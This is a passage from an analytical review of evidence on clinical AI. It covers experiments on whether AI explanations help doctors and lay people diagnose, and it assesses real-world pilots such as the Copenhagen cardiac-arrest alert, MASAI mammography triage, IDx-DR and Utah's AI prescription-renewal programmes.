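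The physicians had the much harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases. Their first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of the images without AI help, and their accuracy rose by about 21 points when they used an AI that was right about 79% of the time. The AI's answer alone helped most (26 points) and the written explanation least (18 points). Zewe reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, which matches the averages, but a difference of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

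Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues think doctors check an explanation against what they already know, whereas lay people use it to form their opinion. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Biomedical Informatics at Columbia University, calls doctors' expertise a "firewall".

That may be right, but the physicians' accuracy was also so low to begin with that it couldn't fall much. A doctor who would have misdiagnosed a photograph anyway scores no worse if she adopts the AI's wrong diagnosis. The lay participants started at about 70% accuracy, so wrong advice could lower their scores much more.

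Xu and colleagues tried to deal with this by giving the same task to 320 medical students. They called a participant "deferential" if all her correct answers were on images the AI also got right. The proportion of deferential participants was about 7 points higher among students than among physicians. This is better evidence that expertise protects people, because both groups did the same task, but the measure can also count people who ignore the AI as deferential. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get both of two AI-wrong images wrong 78% of the time, and so count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5%), since some of them probably weren't deferring.

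Written explanations did help the physicians judge their own accuracy. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without AI. This could be useful in a clinic because a doctor who feels unsure when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient.

The physicians' AI was also more accurate than it would have been in a clinic. The researchers chose images so that it would be right about 79% of the time, but in the model's own tests its average accuracy across the four main diseases was 48%. This difference matters because accuracy can determine whether an AI reduces disparities. They cite an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues in which an AI with 84% accuracy narrowed the gap in primary care physicians' diagnostic accuracy between light and dark skin, while one with 47% accuracy widened it.

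### Radiologists reading a language model's reasons

Written explanations did better in a 2026 experiment with specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 20 cases each to 101 American radiologists, who had almost 14 years of medical experience on average. Each case consisted of a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in their diagnosis.

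One group worked without AI. The others got a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes. Its accuracy depended on the format, so some groups got better advice than others. The ranges in the table show that radiologists' willingness to follow a diagnosis also varied with whether the explanation was correct.

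| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors. This is true only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. The reasoning group did better than the diagnosis-only group partly because it got better advice and partly because it accepted correct diagnoses more often.

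The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the quality of the advice. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with the reasoning. In cases where GPT-4 had done equally well in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis only, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. The researchers note that this second comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference. Reasoning probably still helps radiologists somewhat, though by less than 12 points.

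The list's poor result is surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. Length doesn't explain the result, because the list and the reasoning were about equally long.

The reasoning could have helped even if it wasn't faithful, because a radiologist can check many of its claims against the scan.

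### Smaller experiments

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) compared an AI that explained its diagnoses with one that did not. Seventy-six dermatologists each judged 16 magnified images of melanomas and moles. The developers had trained the system on dermatologists' annotations, so its explanations named features that dermatologists use and marked where they appeared. The system's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 86.5% on images from the same source as its training data and 76.9% on images from elsewhere.

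The dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's answer and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation. The gain of 2.8 points amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22, and the benefit didn't vary with experience. These figures combine the images the AI got right with those it got wrong, so they don't show whether the dermatologists became better at rejecting the AI's mistakes.

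Some of the gain could also come from seeing the images twice, because every dermatologist judged them first with the unexplained AI and then with the explained one. An earlier study from the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations made dermatologists more confident and more trusting. According to Xu and colleagues, it found no significant effect on accuracy.

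Chanda and colleagues also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. Without explanations, the dermatologists looked at about 20 points on the screen on average when they disagreed with the AI, compared with 14 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 23 and 17. This suggests that they didn't just accept the AI's answers without checking. However, the difficulty of the images may also explain the difference, because people look longer at difficult images and disagree about them more often.

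Doctors can prefer one explanation to another even if neither makes them more accurate. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners diagnose 40 lung cases each with the help of a conversational AI. The AI explained its answers with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text, and it made more mistakes in one half of the cases than in the other. Decision trees took the least mental effort, and flowcharts took the most time. The doctors trusted highlighted text most and liked it best. The format didn't significantly affect their accuracy, which was 97.5% with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one. But each case had only three possible answers and the doctors got nearly all of them right, so no format could have improved accuracy much. The experiment also didn't include a group without explanations.

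In an experiment on breast cancer at the Stevens Institute of Technology, by contrast, more explanation lowered clinicians' accuracy.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from whether people could check the explanation. A radiologist with 14 years of experience can compare each step of GPT-4's reasoning with the scan and the case description. Someone who learned the warning signs of melanoma ten minutes ago can see that a mole is irregular but doesn't know how often harmless moles are irregular too. The Chanda explanations were probably easy to check because they used features that dermatologists already look for.

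The explanations also served different purposes. GPT-4 gave the radiologists reasons for its own diagnosis, and its reasoning was associated with a better diagnosis on average. GPT-4V defended another model's output whether or not it was correct, like the rhetorician Lim and colleagues imagine, so its text could only make things worse when that output was wrong.

The difficulty of the cases limits what an experiment can find. Physicians in the skin study were wrong so often that bad advice could hardly lower their accuracy, and general practitioners in the lung study were right so often that no explanation could help them much. The skin study therefore doesn't show that doctors generally resist bad advice, nor does the lung study show that the format of an explanation never matters.

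The results also depend on the AI's error rate. In all of these experiments the AI was right more often than wrong, which favours any explanation that makes people agree with it. If the same lay people had used a much worse AI, the written text would have lowered their accuracy instead of raising it.

### How accurate the AI has to be

A short calculation shows where that change happens. Suppose that the AI is right in a proportion *p* of cases, and that an explanation adds *g* points to people's accuracy when it is right and costs them *l* points when it is wrong. The average change in their accuracy is then

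*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

An explanation helps on average only if *p*, the share of cases in which the AI is right, is greater than *l* / (*g* + *l*), where *g* is the explanation's benefit when the AI is right and *l* is its harm when the AI is wrong. If the harm is twice the benefit, the AI must be right more than two thirds of the time for the explanation to help.

The break-even point is how often the AI must be right for its gains to offset its losses, with both measured in the same comparison. For lay people in the skin experiment, the AI with written text added 13.4 points when it was right and subtracted 21.1 when it was wrong, compared with no AI. These people would do better without it if it were right less than 21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1), or 61%, of the time. The break-even point is 14.6 / (8.6 + 14.6), or 63%, for the AI's answer alone, and between 61% and 62% for the other two displays.

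Compared with showing the AI's answer alone, adding the text raised accuracy by 4.8 points (13.4 − 8.6) when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points (21.1 − 14.6) when the AI was wrong. At those rates, adding the text improves average accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5)). The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so the text raised average accuracy by about 3 points. With an AI that was right half the time, it would have lowered average accuracy by about 1 point.

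Measuring the gain and the loss against different baselines gives the wrong break-even point. If someone combined the 4.8-point gain from adding text to the bare answer with the 21.1-point drop from no AI to AI with text, the break-even point would seem to be 81%, and the text would seem barely worth including.

The 4.8 and 6.5 could each be due to chance, so the true break-even point could be well above or below 58%. The calculation also assumes that *g* and *l* stay the same however accurate the AI is, but people who notice an AI making a lot of mistakes may stop following it, whether or not it gives explanations.

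The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If a patient group thinks each wrong decision the text causes is four times as bad as each right decision it causes is good, the loss counts as 26 points instead of 6.5, and the break-even point rises to 84%, just above the AI's accuracy in the experiment. This weighting is not unreasonable for melanoma, since someone whom the text talks out of seeing a doctor may die, while someone it persuades to go unnecessarily usually loses an afternoon. Errors that cause an unnecessary visit should get a lower weight.

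What matters is how accurate the AI is on the patient's kind of case. If an AI were right about 83% of all moles but only half of the unusual ones, a written explanation would help most people but make things worse for those with unusual moles. A developer who knows this could leave out the explanation for such moles, or tell the user to see a doctor without suggesting a diagnosis. According to Columbia DBMI, lead author Xu wants health AI to show clearly when people should not rely much on its answer.

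The calculation gives no reason to add text for physicians. Wrong advice barely harmed their diagnoses, so the AI's answer was useful at any accuracy, but adding text seemed to reduce the benefit of right advice. If that reduction wasn't due to chance, *g* is negative compared with the answer alone, and the text would not improve their diagnoses however accurate the AI was. The text might still be worth including because it made their confidence more accurate.

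### Whether human review catches errors

Human review protects patients only if the reviewer notices when the AI is wrong and knows what to do instead. In the best-known experiment on this, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

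When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. Experience helped, but even the experts often followed the supposed AI's wrong suggestions.

The researchers planted the errors, and a 30% error rate is high for a screening system, so these percentages don't show how many mistakes radiologists let through in practice. Real errors could be harder to catch because they are rare and reviewers get used to the system being right, or easier if they are obvious to a human. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, treats simulated reading experiments as a sign of harm that still needs confirmation. It also reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply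 when an AI failed to flag a cancer, which left them with no mark to question.

Training may not solve the problem. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice from a language model. Untrained doctors might have done even worse, so the trial doesn't show that training is useless.

Doctors can also spot an error without finding the right diagnosis. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it gave its reasoning. Out of 100 such cases, the radiologists would have kept about 73 of the 80 right diagnoses and rejected about 14 of the 20 wrong ones. If they had corrected every wrong diagnosis they rejected, they would have scored about 87%. But the researchers report that GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so the radiologists must have scored below 80%. They therefore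 found the right diagnosis in at most about half of the cases where they correctly rejected GPT-4's.

This result is less alarming than it sounds because the experiment required radiologists to enter a diagnosis, whereas in practice a radiologist who doubts the AI but doesn't know the answer can ask a colleague or order another scan. A hospital that relies on human review needs to give doctors time for these checks, or it will lose much of the benefit of catching errors.

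Reviewers can also go wrong by ignoring good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have gained so little from using it because they didn't know what to ask or because they discounted answers they disagreed with.

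### Who should answer first

A doctor who sees the AI's answer before thinking about the case may look only for evidence that supports it. Xu and colleagues tested whether committing to an answer first would prevent this. Some participants judged each image before seeing the AI's advice. The others saw the advice immediately and later got a chance to reconsider with it hidden.

Among both lay people and physicians, those who saw the AI's output first ended up as accurate as those who answered first. Seeing the AI first did seem to make people more deferential. The proportion of deferential lay people was about 8 percentage points higher, though this could be chance. Among physicians with written explanations, it was 19 points higher, but with only about 19 physicians for each combination of display and order, that is a difference of three or four people. Xu and colleagues overstate their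 results when they call them clear evidence for letting the human answer first.

However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software which found that its suggestions made doctors more accurate when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. A doctor who has already decided may be as reluctant to give up her own wrong answer as she would have been to reject the AI's.

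In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, Everett and colleagues tested an AI that gave its opinion either before or after the clinician did. The clinician and the AI, a language model, assessed each case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians using conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%.

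This result was much better than that of the earlier GPT-4 trial, where access to a similar model made no difference. The summary is a plausible reason, because it showed clinicians each disagreement instead of leaving them to find it. If so, how a system handles disagreement matters more than whether the clinician or the AI gives an opinion first.

Asking the doctor to answer before seeing the AI's advice still seems sensible when a mistake would be serious and there is time, which the Copenhagen dispatcher doesn't have. It takes little effort and apparently doesn't lower accuracy. It also leaves a record of her initial answer, so the hospital can count how often the AI's advice corrected her and how often it led her to abandon a right answer. With those numbers, the hospital could work out the break-even point for its own doctors instead of using one based on lay people looking at moles.

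### What simulated cases leave out

None of the decisions in these experiments affected a patient. Doctors might check the AI's advice more carefully if a mistake could kill someone, or less carefully at the end of a long shift with a full waiting room. Only trials in clinics can show which effect would be larger.

The mix of diseases in the cases also differed from what people would see at work. Half the moles in the skin experiment were melanomas, whereas almost all the moles people worry about are harmless. When melanomas are rare, an AI can be right about nearly every mole and still miss most of the melanomas, so its overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether people should follow it.

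Written cases also favour the AI. They contain little besides the relevant facts, so nobody has to decide which questions to ask or notice that the patient seems more ill than his test results suggest. One of the radiology cases described scans showing a mass behind the right eye and many more in the liver, so GPT-4 didn't need to find these on the images. Its lead over the radiologists might shrink or disappear in a hospital where somebody has to find them first. In the skin experiment, by contrast, doctors lacked information they would normally have, because they had to make a diagnosis from a photograph without examining the patient or knowing her history.

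The experiments were also short. A participant who judges 12 or 20 cases has little chance to learn when the system tends to fail, as a doctor might over several months, and no time to become complacent or lose skill. Most of the language-model results come from GPT-4 and GPT-4V, which are several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which raises *p* in the formula, but their explanations for the remaining ones may be more convincing, which would raise *l*.

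## Trials and pilots of systems with increasing autonomy

Researchers and companies have tested on real patients AI systems ranging from an alert that a dispatcher may ignore to pumps that give insulin before anyone reviews the dose.

### A cardiac arrest alert that dispatchers could ignore

The Copenhagen alert has no effect unless a dispatcher acts on it. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested it on emergency calls from September 2018 to December 2019. The software recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a random number determined whether the alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen or stayed hidden. Dispatchers who heeded an alert had instructions to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately.

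Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1%), and those who didn't see it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Both groups took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest, roughly 20 seconds longer than the software. They started instructing callers in resuscitation about equally often (64.8% with the alert, 61.9% without). The trial did not compare survival.

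Yet across all 169,049 calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while the dispatchers detected 77.5%. It also raised far more false alarms. Only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' suspicions. Dispatchers who have learned that about four in five alerts are false have good reason to hesitate, even when an alert comes with an explanation.

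Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of only 2.7%. That is about 28 more ambulances for each extra arrest recognised, which might be worth it in a city with ambulances to spare.

The trial also had little chance of finding a benefit. The researchers planned it to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but they counted only confirmed arrests that the software had recognised. Dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of those, so even perfect performance would have added only 9.5 points. A real gain of two or three points could look like chance in a trial of this size. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so anything they learned from the alerts could have helped them when no alert appeared.

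Nobody has established why the dispatchers didn't follow the alerts more often. Blomberg and colleagues think they should have trained the dispatchers more, and they want the software to raise fewer false alarms. Hildt suspects that the missing explanation, poor communication and a lack of trust all played a part. The trial can't show whether an explanation would have helped, because no dispatcher received one. A new trial could compare no alert, a bare alert, and an alert showing which of the caller's words raised the probability.

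### Choosing how many radiologists read a mammogram

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial there, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. No one had to approve dropping the second reader, but a radiologist still read every mammogram and could recall any woman for more tests. The radiologists saw the score and marks on suspicious areas, though not the reasons for them.

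The trial randomised about 106,000 women. With the AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. The share of women recalled unnecessarily was almost the same, at 1.5% with the AI and 1.4% without. Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, since some of the extra ones might never have harmed them.

A better test is how many women are diagnosed with breast cancer between screenings, because these cancers include ones that screening missed. In January 2026, the MASAI researchers reported 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer, but the data are compatible with anything from about a third fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI triage isn't much worse than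 two readers, and weaker evidence that it is better.

The AI changed the number of readers and also showed them where to look. The trial tested these changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the results. It did not test leaving low-risk mammograms to the AI alone, which would be a much bigger step.

### Diagnosing eye disease without a doctor

In 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. The main evidence came from a trial led by Michael Abràmoff, the founder of the company that makes IDx-DR. Staff at ten primary care clinics photographed the eyes of 900 people with diabetes, and a separate reading centre judged the same eyes from more detailed images. IDx-DR detected more than mild diabetic eye disease in 87.2% of the patients who had it and correctly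 cleared 90.7% of the others.

The software recommended either referring the patient to an eye specialist or screening her again in a year. It gave no reason for its result, but if the photographs were inadequate, it gave no diagnosis and the operator had to take new ones. It could give a result for 96.1% of patients. Withholding a diagnosis when photographs are inadequate probably protects patients more than a heat map would, because it prevents one kind of error without requiring anyone to notice it.

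Accuracy doesn't show that patients benefit, so later trials measured what happened in clinics. The ACCESS trial randomised 164 young people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, to an AI eye examination during their diabetes appointment or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. The comparison is a little unfair because the referral group had to make another appointment, but avoiding that extra step is the main reason to put the software in a diabetes clinic. Only 64% of patients with an abnormal AI result went on to see an eye specialist.

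Abràmoff's group also tested whether autonomous screening lets a specialist clinic in Bangladesh see more patients. On days when the AI's results determined which people with diabetes needed the specialist, the clinic completed 1.59 patient visits per hour for each specialist, about 40% more than the 1.14 on other days. Neither trial was long enough to show whether fewer people lost their sight.

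### Reporting normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by Oxipit, writes the reports for chest X-rays that it classes as normal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. It has European certification to do this without a radiologist. A radiologist who never opens the image can't stop a wrong report, and an explanation is of little use when the output is that the X-ray shows nothing abnormal.

The commentary *Beyond autonomy* (2026) credits ChestLink with 99.9% sensitivity and with reporting 36.4% of normal X-rays by itself. The study it cites gives less flattering figures. Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran the software on old X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It recognised 99.1% of the abnormal ones, and it could have reported 28% of the normal ones alone. (The 36.4% matches a Finnish study of primary care patients.)

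Because most of the Danish patients had something abnormal on their X-ray, the software would have taken over only 7.8% of the reports. It would save more work in a clinic where most people are healthy. The radiologists' original reports mentioned an abnormality in only 72% of the abnormal X-rays, and the software missed fewer. But radiologists often leave out minor or long-standing findings on purpose, so these omissions don't necessarily mean they overlooked a disease. The study was retrospective, so it can't show what doctors would do differently after receiving an automatic report.

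### Automated insulin delivery

For about a decade, people with type 1 diabetes have used pumps that adjust insulin delivery automatically. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin. With most of these systems, the wearer still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal.

In a six-month American trial of one such system, Control-IQ, 168 people aged 14 or over used either the automated pump or a sensor with a non-automated pump. The automated group's glucose was in the target range 61% of the time before the trial and 71% during it. The other group stayed at 59%. During the trial, the automated group therefore spent more than two and a half hours a day longer in the target range than the other group.

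This is much more autonomy than the Copenhagen alert has, and an insulin overdose can kill. But the algorithm is tightly limited. It controls one drug and cannot exceed set doses, and if the sensor fails, the pump goes back to a preset flow. The wearer supervises it and can switch off the automation. She sees her glucose level, its trend and recent doses on a screen, so she can notice a problem without understanding the algorithm, and she can correct low glucose by eating something sweet.

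### Prescription renewals in Utah

In October 2025, Utah agreed to waive some of its rules so that a company called Doctronic could renew prescriptions with a system based on language models. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The system has wider agency than a retinal screener because it interviews the patient, looks up records, checks for drug interactions and decides what to do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out these steps:

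1. An outside service confirms the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks that the name matches. If it can't, it refuses the request.
3. The software looks up the patient's latest prescription in Surescripts, a prescription network. If it finds a newer one with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a doctor.
4. It asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests.
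5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then approves the renewal or refers the patient to a doctor.
6. It sends approved renewals to the patient's pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI system.

The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of 192 drugs ranged from vitamin D to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two drugs have since come off the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills.

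Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one of Doctronic's doctors. The state can end the agreement at any time. Before the interview starts, patients must be told that they are dealing with AI, how the company will use their data and where they can complain.

For explainability, the agreement relies mainly on a log of every decision point, which Doctronic says in its proposal will ensure "full traceability of the clinical reasoning process". That claim is too strong if it refers to the model's written reasons, which may not have determined its decision. But the log can reliably show which prescription the software retrieved and what the patient answered. If a patient reported dizziness and the software approved her blood pressure drug without asking further questions, a reviewer would see the mistake.

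The software does the same job throughout the pilot, but its autonomy increases over three phases. Under the original agreement, doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Utah later changed the condition for leaving the first phase. Doctronic must now complete 250 reviewed prescriptions in each group of drugs instead of 250 overall, and the state must approve each group's move to the second phase. This is a clear improvement, because 250 cases spread over 192 drugs average barely more than one per drug, and good decisions about hay fever tablets are poor evidence that the system will make good decisions about blood thinners.

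A review of 250 renewals may still be too small for the riskier drugs. If doctors find no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, based on a common rule of thumb that puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of cases. That rate might be acceptable for a vitamin, but probably not for a blood thinner. It would make more sense to require more reviewed cases for drugs that can do more harm.

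### What the Utah results show

Doctronic's doctors judged the results from the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. Out of 100 requests, the software would therefore recommend about 72 renewals. The first doctor would question six or seven of these, and about two would have neither doctor's support.

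The 97% agreement rate may overstate the software's performance. The second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer method would also send the second doctor some renewals the first had approved. Both doctors judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so if it did not ask about an important symptom, they might not have known. The doctors also work with the company, although the state has begun an independent review.

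The software declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. The doctors agreed with 69% of these decisions and thought the rest were too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would save some patients an unnecessary wait, but could also let through more renewals that a doctor should have stopped. The agreement rates from the first five months would not apply to the adjusted system.

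The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months after the launch. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident by then, and Doctronic had rated the risk from disagreements between its software and its doctors as minor to moderate at most. These findings are mildly reassuring, but they are little evidence of what the software would do alone, because a clinician had to authorise every renewal. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

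The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. It had heard that patients liked being able to use the service at any hour and in several languages. Nobody has shown that patients miss fewer doses because of the service. The published figures include no comparison group of patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way, so they can't show whether the software makes more or fewer mistakes than doctors do.

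The company's claims go much further. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* quotes Oskowitz calling the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor". At the launch, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent care cases in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these data impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. But Oskowitz and his co-founder, Matt Pavelle, co-wrote the study, and it tested treatment of new complaints rather than prescription renewals. Choosing those treatments well is weak evidence that the AI would notice when a patient who feels well should stop a drug she has taken for years. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so the treatment plans must often have matched when the diagnoses didn't.

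Doctors disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, calls them meaningful. Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026 and complained that it had learned of the pilot only after launch. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) defends the pilot as a controlled test under a thoroughly vetted safety plan. The state didn't suspend it, but the board and the policy office have since formed a joint working group. The board was right to object to the timing, because earlier notice would have let it raise its concerns about supervision before any patient used the system.

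The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record, and compares this with what doctors usually know when they renew a prescription. This comparison is fair for judging whether the software is worse than current practice. But a full record could show a blood test that the patient leaves out of her answers because she has forgotten it or never understood it.

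Seven months into the pilot, the software was still in the first phase. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors remained in the loop while the AI did "all the work". The published results come from a system that recommended renewals for a doctor to authorise, whereas some early news reports described one that renewed prescriptions without a doctor. The two systems have the same agency, but the one that produced the results has much less autonomy.

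Accounts of the second phase also conflict. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample of cases, whereas under the original agreement, doctors review every decision for 1,000 patients. A 10% sample would leave the other 90% of cases unchecked just as the software starts to act alone.

Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026. The state can grant up to two 12-month extensions, but neither is automatic. In November, the policy office posted draft legislation on clinical AI for the state's 2027 session, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

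### Utah's newer pilots

Utah has authorised four other companies to test clinical AI. One is Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for mental health conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce cites its estimate that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care as part of the justification for this pilot. The state announced the other three pilots in October 2026, too recently for useful results.

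| Company | What the software does | Review in the first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Legion Health | renews existing mental health prescriptions | a doctor checks each renewal |
| August AI | renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions | a licensed prescriber checks each renewal |
| Nolla Health | scores acne from photographs and prescribes creams and gels | two doctors check each prescription |
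| Expect Fitness | assigns diagnosis codes and drafts pelvic floor exercise plans | a physical therapist checks each plan |

August AI's pilot seems to address some of the criticisms of Doctronic's pilot. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the company will start with the lower-risk drugs on a list of about 148, connect better with medical records and have its system evaluated by a third party. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that the software screens patients for suicidal thoughts.

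Nolla's pilot goes further than the renewals because its software can write a patient's first prescription. When Doctronic's software renews a drug, a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the treatment. Nolla's software must assess the acne from photographs taken at five angles and choose a treatment itself. To limit the risk, the state allows the software to treat only mild or moderate acne, and only with treatments applied to the skin. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

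Nolla also has pass marks. Before doctors' review can be reduced, its software must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and must never miss a patient it should have stopped or referred. Doctronic's original proposal listed agreement with doctors as a measure but gave no pass mark. Under Nolla's 95% threshold, Doctronic's five-month results would fail on the first doctor's judgement (91%) but pass once the second doctor's was included (97%). A pass mark therefore means little unless the state also specifies how to count agreement.

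Nolla's second condition is more useful for safety. A doctor and an AI can reasonably disagree about which acne cream to try first, but prescribing a cream to someone who should never receive it is clearly an error. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says doctors must resume full review after a severe adverse event or a critical failure in one of these treatment pilots.

### What the successful systems have in common

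The systems with the best evidence do one narrow task with predefined inputs. They also have a point at which they stop or involve a person, and people can discover their mistakes. The table compares them with the Copenhagen alert and Doctronic's system.

| System | Input | When a person takes over | When a mistake may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen alert | anything said in a phone call | the dispatcher always decides | when the ambulance arrives |
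| MASAI triage | a standard mammogram | a radiologist reads every image | at or before the next screening |
| IDx-DR | photographs of both eyes | poor photographs or a positive result | at a specialist visit or a later screening |
| Automated insulin delivery | sensor readings and meals | sensor failure, or whenever the wearer chooses | within minutes or hours |
| Doctronic | identity, drug label, records and answers | conflicting information, a complex case or a request | possibly months later |

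These features don't guarantee success. The Copenhagen alert had a narrow task, an outcome that the researchers could check against a registry, and a trained person in charge, but it didn't clearly improve care. This may be because dispatchers had to decide within seconds whether to act on it, and it was usually wrong. Some of the benefit of the MASAI software and IDx-DR came from their autonomy. The MASAI software could remove the second reader without anyone having to agree, and IDx-DR gave young people their examination on the spot.

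The Copenhagen software could instead send an ambulance automatically when it suspects a cardiac arrest, while the dispatcher keeps questioning the caller and cancels the ambulance if the patient is breathing normally. The dispatcher would have a few minutes to correct a false alarm. This could work better than adding an explanation to the alert, though only a trial could show whether the extra journeys delay help for other patients.

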